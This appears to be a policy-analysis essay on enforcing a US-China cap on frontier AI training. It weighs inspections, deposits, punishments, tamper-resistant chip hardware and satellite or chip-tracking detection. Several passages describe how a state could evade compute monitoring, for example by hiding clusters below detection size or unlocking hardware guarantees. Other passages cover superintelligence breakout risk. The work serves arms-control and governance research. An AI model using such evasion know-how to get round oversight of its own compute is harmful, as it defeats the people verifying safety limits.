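The theory predicted that paying for monitoring would double production from three units to six, but the students produced fewer units than the group that couldn't cheat. The agreement formed only about half the time, and when it did, nearly a third of its members cheated. Joining was hardly worthwhile, since members who complied earned 7.67 on average and members who cheated could expect 7.86, while everybody would have earned 8 with no agreement. Students who stayed outside a working agreement earned about 21.

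McEvoy and colleagues attribute about 62% of the shortfall from the predicted six units to the higher membership requirement and the higher cost of joining, and the rest to the opportunity to cheat. They couldn't explain why so many students cheated when cheating lost money on average. One possible reason is that the students had little to lose. Cheating carried a 20% chance of gaining 4 experimental dollars and an 80% chance of losing 2, for an average loss of 0.8, or eight US cents. Governments would presumably think harder about a secret training run. Even so, the result is another reason to set the detection probability well above the break-even point.

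An agreement between two states is most like the version of the experiment in which everybody had to join, because neither state can benefit from the agreement by staying out. That version was the most productive of the four, but requiring everyone to join did not significantly improve compliance. Compliance matters more for a training cap than it did in the experiment, where the group still got most of the benefit when three students in ten cheated. If two governments each complied 71% of the time, independently of each other, both would be complying only about half the time.

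Deposits may work better than fines. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, had members pay a deposit when they joined and returned it to those who kept their promise. This produced nearly the best possible outcome when the agreement required everyone to join, but it worked much less well, and sometimes did harm, when only some had to. In a later experiment, Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits helped even when they were too small to deter cheating. They attributed this to deposits helping players coordinate. With a deposit, members don't have to collect a fine from an unwilling government, but somebody still has to find out who complied.

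### When inspections reveal too much

Money probably won't decide whether the United States and China can verify a training cap. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the cost of inspections typically negligible compared with that of an arms race. They argue that the information inspectors pick up is a more serious problem. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

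In the model, one state could arm in secret and another could respond by arming or attacking. The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors. For a deal to hold, inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would gain more from using the information than from keeping the deal. If the least intrusive inspection that deters cheating is more intrusive than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

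Gan's illustrative payoffs can show how this happens. Inspections have to detect at least 32% of violations in time, and a state gets 2.5 from the treaty and 1.0 from an open race. Suppose that every percentage point of detection probability also reveals secrets that would add 0.03 to the inspecting state's payoff in a race. That state will keep the treaty if the detection probability is at most 50%, so any level between 32% and 50% works. If every percentage point reveals secrets worth 0.05, the inspecting state will break the treaty above 30%, which is below the 32% minimum, so no level of inspection works.

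A monitoring fee only hurts the state that pays it, while losing a secret also strengthens that state's rival. Coe and Vaynman let the two states compensate each other for this exposure and find that a deal still fails if the inspecting state's payoff from exploiting the information, plus the inspected state's payoff from shutting out the inspectors and arming, exceeds everything the two could share in peace.

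Their model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty. It would be no worse off militarily, and both states would save the cost of an arms race.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

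Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to worry, since the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

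Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided if inspections hadn't threatened Saddam's regime. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the US government was backing coup plots and may have wanted him gone even if he had disarmed. But the case shows that a state can refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating, and that its rival may not believe those are its reasons.

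Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships through spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly to hide its dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty described as the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

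The negotiations over the INF Treaty show how states can make inspections safer. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials then realised that this would give Soviet inspectors access to secret radar and stealth technology, and concluded they couldn't accept their own proposal. They later suggested inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the arrangement was good enough.

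Soviet leaders also came to think they had less to lose from inspections. They decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but wouldn't weaken the country. Governments may overestimate the danger of inspections because their advisers have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. A change of leaders can help. According to a summary by New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible.

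Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said about inspections, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may use espionage as a convenient objection. But similar worries appear in internal documents from very different periods, including a 1951 CIA report that weighed what inspectors would learn about each side.

### Inspecting a data centre

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. They assessed 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more that has nothing to do with the treaty when the technology is widely used.

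| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: inspections must be intrusive, but states can accept them | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no treaties |

AI in general looks like a candidate for the last group, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". A training cap would be easier to verify than a ban on military AI because it would apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to measure how much computation a run used and check that the chips weren't secretly training something else, but they wouldn't have to find out whether the model was for military or civilian use. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option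 for the 1920s. If the great powers had banned all motor vehicles, they could have limited mechanised armies without telling military lorries from civilian ones. They would have lost civilian vehicles, just as a training cap would give up the civilian benefits of larger models.

A cap wouldn't solve the problem of widespread use, because a cluster that trains permitted models may also do commercial or military work. To verify what the cluster was doing, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, records of how the chips are connected and how busy they are, and information about the training. Daley lists what a rival could learn from these disclosures, including how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

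The United States and China would probably fear different losses. The MIRI draft would let Chinese inspectors examine the code and data behind some American training runs, which could expose methods that give American companies part of their lead. China would have less of a lead to lose, but inspectors could learn more there that the United States doesn't already know. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press and runs the inspected sites itself, because visitors there are more likely to see something new. Each government might therefore consider the same inspections unfair.

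One response would be to exempt military sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. That compromise was tolerable because a bomb also needs fissile material, which comes from the kinds of plants inspectors could visit. A military data centre with enough chips, however, could carry out an entire forbidden training run by itself. An exemption would therefore be safe only if the treaty limited how many chips exempt sites could hold, and a government might consider that number a military secret too.

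### Proving compliance without opening the doors

A better reply from advocates of verification is that inspectors may not need to see the secrets. Chips could use cryptography to certify how much computation they had done without disclosing the model, the data or the training method. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The sensor at the missile factory did something similar with much simpler equipment. If such methods worked for AI, both governments could accept a higher detection probability before the loss of secrets became a reason not to join.

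Daley considers this promising but unproven against a hostile state. He says recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which is far from protecting a whole treaty system. Even accurate totals can leak information. A series of reports on chip use might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and a rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements, or store them and analyse them years later with better AI. Improvements in AI could therefore make governments less willing to allow monitoring, even as they make it more effective.

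The methods would also leave some doubt about compliance, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two countries disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required the inspections.

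A neutral inspectorate could see the sensitive details and report only whether each state had complied. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would in principle remove the conflict between detection and secrecy, but both governments would have to trust the inspectorate to report violations and keep spies out. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, so a Chinese government would have good reason to doubt that the inspectors were neutral.

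## Who would punish a violation, and would they carry it out?

Even an inspectorate that both governments trusted could only report a violation. Someone would then have to respond in a way that left the violator worse off than if it had complied. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in *After Detection – What?* (1961), when governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mainly about how to detect secret ones. He thought that even a very high probability of detection would not deter a state that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

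Iklé's study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), discusses four consequences that a violator might fear. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, or take measures that go beyond restoring it. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion, because memories are short. He also doubted that the injured country would keep up sanctions if they endangered policies it cared about more.

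Returning to the situation before the treaty might not deter a violator either. Iklé described the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since the cheater wins if nobody discovers the violation and otherwise ends up where it would have been without the treaty. This weakens deterrence more when the state values the treaty less. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race, so it loses 1.5 if the race resumes. A state that got only 1.1 from the treaty would lose 0.1, and the detection probability needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 95%.

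Iklé therefore preferred punishments that go beyond restoration. The injured country would treat the violation as proof of hostile intent and arm more heavily than it had before the treaty. He called this a "double sacrifice", because the punisher must spend more on defence and risk fiercer military competition. The equivalent punishment for breaking a training cap would be an all-out race in AI development, which could be as dangerous to the punisher as to the cheat.

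### Cooperation as the stake

The simplest punishment available to two rivals is to stop cooperating. Suppose the United States and China play Gan's game over and over, and each learns at the end of a round what the other did. If either cheats, both race in every later round.

The threat works only if governments care about later rounds. Let d, the discount factor, be what a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. It is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the treaty will still matter by then. A state that always complies gets C in every round, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T once and R from then on, which adds up to T + dR/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

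d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With Gan's values, this fraction is about 0.32, so a government that valued the next round only a third as much as the current one would still comply. The break-even detection probability in a single round is the same fraction, but there it applies to the chance of being caught instead of the weight on the future.

That calculation assumes that the other state always discovers a violation after one round. If it discovers only 30% of them, a cheat still gains 0.7 immediately but has only a 30% chance of losing 1.5 in every later round. Complying is then at least as good if

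0.7(1 − d) ≤ 1.5 × 0.3 × d,

which requires d to be at least 0.61. The same threshold deters a state that plans to cheat in every round until its rival finds out, provided that the chance of discovery stays at 30% and the benefits of cheating don't accumulate.

| Chance of discovering a violation in each round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
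| 5% | 0.90 |

Repeated play can therefore make up for poor detection. A government with a discount factor just above 0.90 would comply even if its rival discovered only one violation in 20, a detection rate that would not deter it in a single round. But the discount factor depends on how long a round lasts. If a violation takes two years to discover instead of two months, each round is longer, and a leader facing an election or a succession struggle may care much less about the next one.

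### Mistakes and forgiveness

A permanent race is a harsh response to evidence that might be wrong. Suppose d is 0.9, cheating has a 30% chance per round of setting off a race, and false alarms set one off in 5% of the rounds in which both states comply. If every race is permanent, the treaty lasts 20 rounds on average even if neither state cheats. The discounted average payoff from complying falls from 2.5 to 2.03.

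A shorter punishment does less damage. If the states race for three rounds and then return to the treaty, the threat still deters cheating, and the average payoff rises to 2.34. Two rounds would be too short to deter it. *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2015) makes the same general point about climate treaties, that endless punishment is not the best choice when a mistake can trigger it.

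A temporary race is harder to arrange for AI than for pollution. Countries that stop cutting emissions for three years can start again in the fourth, but countries that race for three rounds to train stronger models will still have those models afterwards, and perhaps better algorithms too. They might have to negotiate a new cap, and the state that did better in the race would have less reason to agree.

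The injured state may also prefer to forgive, as in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues. A state that expects forgiveness can cheat for one round, receive a payoff of 3.2, and then return to 2.5. Harstad and colleagues find that the possibility of renegotiation reduces the realistic penalty and can make free riding more attractive.

Barrett's solution for environmental treaties, in which the violator makes amends, would also work with Gan's payoffs. The violator could restrain itself for one round while its rival advanced. The rival would get 3.2 in that round, so it would not want to waive the punishment. The violator would get 0.6 instead of 2.5, losing 1.9 one round after gaining 0.7 by cheating. A discount factor of 0.37 is enough to deter cheating this way, slightly higher than the 0.32 needed when the punishment is a permanent race.

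This could mean that after an American violation, China trained a model above the cap and the United States did nothing to stop it. It's hard to imagine an American president accepting that, and the larger model would carry risks for both countries. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a milder form of amends, in which the violator temporarily accepts more intrusive inspections. This would help with another problem they mention, which is that after one secret data centre is discovered, other states can't be sure how many more there are. But extra inspections are a light penalty, and a state might cheat if it expected nothing worse.

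### When there may be no next round

The main objection to relying on repeated play to enforce AI agreements is that a successful breakout could leave the violator with nothing to fear in later rounds.

The repeated game can include this possibility. Suppose that a round of cheating has a probability b of producing a permanent lead, which pays the cheat T in every later round. Otherwise, the rival discovers the violation and both race. The condition for compliance becomes

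d(1 − b) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

A chance of breakout, b, makes cheating more attractive, as impatience does. If b is 50%, the discount factor has to be at least 0.64 to prevent cheating, and if b is above 68%, a state will cheat however patient it is. These thresholds depend on the assumption that a permanent lead is worth only 3.2 per round. If it were worth 10, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 would cheat whenever its chance of breakout was above about 16%.

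Those who think treaties can work reply that a lead may be temporary or contestable. The rival could resume development with its own chips, steal the new model or sabotage the project. Cheating first would then improve a state's odds of winning without guaranteeing it. Aarne and Petrie build their model on this idea. Their model doesn't need later rounds of cooperation, because a single violation restarts the race, which then runs to its end.

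They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. Winning is worth U, the race has a probability D of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides, and the first state to defect has a probability W of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither state wants to defect if

U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. They think fast detection could plausibly keep it below that, since two equal rivals that restarted at the same moment would each have a 50% chance.

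The result is sensitive to the value of winning, as they acknowledge. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74% to 56%, and a small head start would be enough to make defection worthwhile. A higher risk of catastrophe works in the other direction. By the inequality, the agreement is stable even against a certain winner if D is above 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/U, which doesn't follow from its own condition.)

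Treating defeat as equivalent to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it probably is. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would rather be dominated by a human rival than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in their example would be 61% instead of 74%.

The state that is ahead is harder to satisfy. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join for plausible values of the other quantities. With the values in their example, however, that state would get a payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% or more, or if the state that was behind offered it concessions.

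### Comparing the responses

The possible responses to a violation range from doing nothing to going to war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines what states did in four historical cases, including whether the violator could fend off a response and whether it cared more about the outcome than the enforcers did. Both questions raise difficulties for enforcing a treaty between the United States and China, because each country can hurt the other badly in return.

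| Response | Speed | Cost to the punisher | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume its own AI development | Fast if it has kept its chips and staff | A race, with the added risk of catastrophe | Good if holding back alone would be worse |
| Restrict trade and chips | Slow, because the violator can use the chips it already has | Lost trade and possible retaliation | Fair at first, but hard to sustain |
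| Keep the violator's deposit | Fast once somebody has judged the case | Almost none | Good if a neutral party holds the deposit |
| Sabotage or attack the project | Hours to weeks | Retaliation, possibly war | Doubtful against a nuclear power |

Most models of an AI treaty assume that an injured state would respond to a violation by resuming development. With Gan's values, the state would rather do that than hold back alone, but resuming doesn't stop the violator's project.

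Trade restrictions do more damage to the violator than to a punisher that can buy and sell elsewhere. But the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold as a punishment. It could strengthen the threat by lifting some restrictions when the treaty began and promising to reimpose them after a violation. Restrictions would also come too late to stop a secret training run on chips that China already had, although they would make later runs harder.

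Sanctions usually require help from other countries, which may not feel threatened by the violation. Roberts observed that East Asian members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern members took little in North Korea's. Other governments may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s, many American allies didn't believe the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that allies can find it convenient to argue about the evidence, since accepting it would oblige them to act. Evidence of a forbidden training run would be more technical and probably just as easy to dispute.

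### Deposits and safer investments

*Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) sets two requirements for a penalty. It must be large enough to deter violations, and the other members must be willing to impose it. A deposit meets the second requirement more easily than a fine does.

It is less clear whether a deposit could be large enough. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a violation in time. With Gan's values, the threat of a race would deter cheating only if the violator also lost a deposit worth at least 1.3. That is nearly as much as the 1.5 a state gains from having a treaty instead of a race. If the injured state were unwilling to restart its programme, the deposit would have to be worth 3.5. A few billion dollars in a Swiss bank would be far too little to deter a government that hoped to gain a lasting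 military lead.

Chips might make a better deposit than money, because a country that forfeited them would lose the equipment it needed for a race. Scher and colleagues mention an optional measure of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. However, the host country would have to resist pressure from a superpower, which few countries could do.

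A treaty can also reduce the temptation to cheat, so a lighter punishment is enough. In each round of the model by Harstad and colleagues, countries invest in technology and then decide how much to pollute. If they are patient enough, they can cooperate fully and invest the efficient amount. If they aren't, the best agreement they can sustain requires them to invest more than the efficient amount in clean technology, such as wind power, because a country that already has wind farms gains less by breaking its promise to burn less coal. They must also invest less than the efficient amount in drilling and, more controversially, in adapting to climate change, since a country that can cope with a warmer climate has less to lose if cooperation ends.

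The countries most tempted to cheat have to invest the most in this way. But negotiators usually ask less of reluctant countries so that they will join, which leaves those countries more tempted to cheat afterwards.

Data centres that run models well but train them badly could play the role of wind farms under a training cap. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training models requires much faster connections between chips than running them does. A country whose data centres had slow connections could serve its users but would gain less from a secret violation. If this lowered T from 3.2 to 2.8 in Gan's example, the discount factor needed with 30% detection would fall from 0.61 to 0.40.

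But slow connections would also delay the injured state's response. Harstad and colleagues describe the same trade-off in research on cartels and arms races, where less capacity reduces both the temptation to cheat and the severity of retaliation. Slow connections would probably improve compliance if only a large declared data centre could be used to cheat, and worsen it if the cheating state had a hidden one with fast connections.

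### What the MIRI draft allows

The MIRI draft combines a formal procedure with a right to act alone. A government that suspects a violation notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can investigate. It can order more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

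Either the United States or China could veto a Council decision against itself, but no state needs the Council's permission for a Protective Action. Any member may take one on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, after trying milder measures if there is time. That member must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate if the action is measured.

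That promise would be worth little if American missiles had just destroyed a Chinese data centre, or Chinese missiles an American one. Scher and colleagues list precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of these targets belonged to a nuclear-armed state. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, faced sanctions instead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions didn't stop it.

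The draft is more convincing about countries outside the agreement. In an essay on such countries, MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies essential machines. A coalition of China, the United States and its close allies could deny new chips to everyone else, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. The coalition would also offer newcomers access to its computing centres, help with their monitoring costs, and ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed outside.

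Members that want to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable their chip clusters before leaving. They would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A small country might comply, but a superpower that wanted to leave in order to race would have no reason to give up its chips first, so the clause adds little to the threat of attack that backs it.

MIRI recognises that enforcement could fail. If a state rushed to build superintelligence and others with their own chips weren't sure they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that deterrence cannot be enough, because some powerful actors will want superintelligence whatever the risk. Members would have to make violations impossible, as the Allies in the Second World War set out to defeat Germany, not just deter it. The comparison fits a rogue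 project in a small country better than a secret project by one of the two leading members, whose cooperation the coalition needs.

### Hardware that reports and hardware that blocks

Building the rules into the chips could make some violations impossible. Aarne and Petrie study a proposed device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a tamper-resistant processor that would sit next to an AI chip and control or certify what that chip does. It could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the devices report how each country uses its chips, and the other countries decide how to respond to a violation. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices block forbidden computations, such as training above a cap, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most member states.

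Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement, in which devices report violations, would probably be more stable than one in which devices block them, because a defector would have a smaller head start. If the devices report a violation quickly, the rival can put its own unrestricted chips to work at once, and neither side's odds move far from 50%. If the devices block violations and one state secretly finds a way around them, its rival's chips remain locked, and the cheat pulls ahead while the rival looks for its own way to unlock them. The cheat could also refuse to sign any change to the rules.

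Their inequality shows how this could reverse a government's decision. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If a defector has a 60% chance of winning under a verification-based agreement and an 80% chance under a ruleset-based one, defection is worth 0.81 under the first and 1.08 under the second, compared with 1 for complying. A state that knew how to unlock its chips would therefore comply with the verification-based agreement but cheat on the ruleset-based one, even though the latter was meant to prevent cheating.

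Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a state that could gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Reporting the violation would then be useless, and blocking it would be better. They estimate that, with nearly instant reports, the state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. Their estimate depends on the devices covering the chips that the violator uses. A state that trained on hidden chips without the devices could have far longer under either agreement.

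The size of the head start also doesn't fully measure stability, because it leaves out how often a state could defect. Under a verification-based agreement, any government can defect whenever it thinks defecting is worthwhile. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, defection with a 60% chance of victory would be worth 1.08, and the government would defect. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the same government could use its declared chips to cheat only if it found a way around the devices. Blocking is therefore better protection against a government that badly wants to win, as long as the devices are very hard to defeat. No one has yet shown that they would withstand years of effort by a major intelligence service that has the chips in its possession.

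When a verification-based agreement collapses, both countries can immediately use all their chips for anything the treaty had forbidden. Aarne and Petrie expect that this could produce an extremely fast and dangerous race. The threat of such a race might deter a violation, but if it didn't, both countries would be in more danger than if their chips took months to unlock.

Scher and colleagues mention another possibility that their draft does not adopt. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's declared clusters. An injured state could then disable much of the violator's computing capacity without bombing it or joining a race. But a state that planned to break out with hidden chips could use its switch first, and its rival would lose the means to respond.

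## How well could a secret frontier training run be detected?

Locks, switches and automatic reports do nothing about a cluster of chips that nobody has declared, so a training cap depends on how likely inspectors are to find one. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the detection probability reaches about 32%. No well-founded estimate of the real probability seems to exist, and the same is true of the delay before discovery. Researchers have published a mixture of measurements, expert estimates and assumptions:

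| What a treaty model needs | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips accounted for | 78% traced to an owner today; 98.5% located under Plan A | Count from public data; expert estimate |
| Chance of finding an undeclared site | One program found every site above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample and missed all four smaller ones | Small test on sites that nobody was known to be hiding |
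| Chance of finding misuse of declared chips | One prototype distinguished training from inference | Experiment on four chips |
| Delay before discovery | Nothing for a whole system | Assumed |
| False alarms | A few observations from the prototype | Mostly assumed |
| Cost | Prices of some parts, such as satellite images | Measured for parts, assumed for the whole |

### What a violation would look like

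A training cap determines how large a violation has to be, and therefore how visible it is. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts the peak speed of 16 H100 chips at 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 9.9 × 10^14 per chip. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so a more realistic figure is 40% of peak, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip.

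The time a training run takes is its total number of operations divided by the combined speed of the chips. A thousand H100s need 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, and 16 need about five years. MIRI assumes that the chips always run at peak speed, so its figures imply about two years for the 16 chips.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
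| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

*How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposed agreements that would ban training above a limit, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The highest limit is by far the easiest to verify, because a violator would need an enormous site for most of a year, but it also permits runs a thousand times larger than the lowest limit does. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24, which provides a wider safety margin but is much harder for inspectors to verify.

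A secret run just above 10^24 FLOP would give a state very little advantage today, since developers had already trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025. A state that wanted a lead over existing models would need a much bigger run, which inspectors would be more likely to find. A model of compliance with a training cap therefore needs at least two detection probabilities, one for violations that only break the rule and a higher one for violations that could change the balance of power.

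### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to focus on tracking chips because searching for secret data centres is less reliable. A hidden site may be hard to recognise, and several sites can work together as one, but chips come from a short supply chain that governments can monitor.

Governments would first declare their existing chips, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centres to count them. Security cameras would then show whether anyone removed any chips. Future chips could also report their location by replying to servers around the world, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, while location reports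 probably need chips that are better protected against tampering.

New chips should be easier to track than existing ones, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* reports that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible at present. If inspectors lost track of production, governments could stop it as a last resort.

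Existing chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China without naming the company, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. The sites Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of all the chips, partly because it looked only for very large sites.

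The AI Futures Project's estimate of 98.5% is an untested forecast of what a treaty could achieve, and it assumes that the American and Chinese governments would use customer records and other information that outside researchers don't have. Even if it is right, the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If these were all H100s and worked together, they could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^27 in about three months. They would also draw around 300 MW, so a state that had kept them off the register would still have to hide a very large industrial site or many smaller ones.

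The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases, so the range is more informative than the median. Under a treaty, inspectors could check inside factories and data centres, which export officials generally cannot do. But chips smuggled before the treaty would be missing from the inspectors' initial records.

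### Searching for undeclared sites

Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes their recognisable features, including the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling-tower fans. A series of images shows how fast construction is progressing. At two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, the images were inconsistent with what the companies had announced. But the images can't show the chips inside a building or what they are computing. The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

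The main published test of detection by size used a program by Joshua Clymer to look for data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the program recognised every site in its sample above 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that. Big sites need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size, while smaller ones can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. This result rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a state that tried to hide a larger one might succeed.

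Electricity records become less useful at about the same scale. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily day and night, so inspectors couldn't assume that every customer with steady demand was training AI. They would also need to get the records from local utilities, and a government running a secret project could withhold or falsify them.

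Other sources can narrow the search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. News reports and social media posts could reveal its construction. Inspectors could then visit suspected sites if the treaty allowed it. Inspections are good for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole country, because inspectors can visit only a tiny fraction of its buildings.

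*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even all these methods together can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively conceals them, although sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. This is an expert judgement without a detection probability. The gap in detection is serious for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs only a thousand chips. It is much smaller for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would take eight years even on 10,000 H100s.

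### Checking declared data centres

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are and have to find out what they have been used for. They can check a random sample of the work, which is impossible at a site they don't know about. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator records everything the chips are used for and shows that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden run.

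To rule out a secret training run, inspectors need a nearly complete record of a data centre's computing time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for about 90% of the computing time over a month, or more than 99% over a year.

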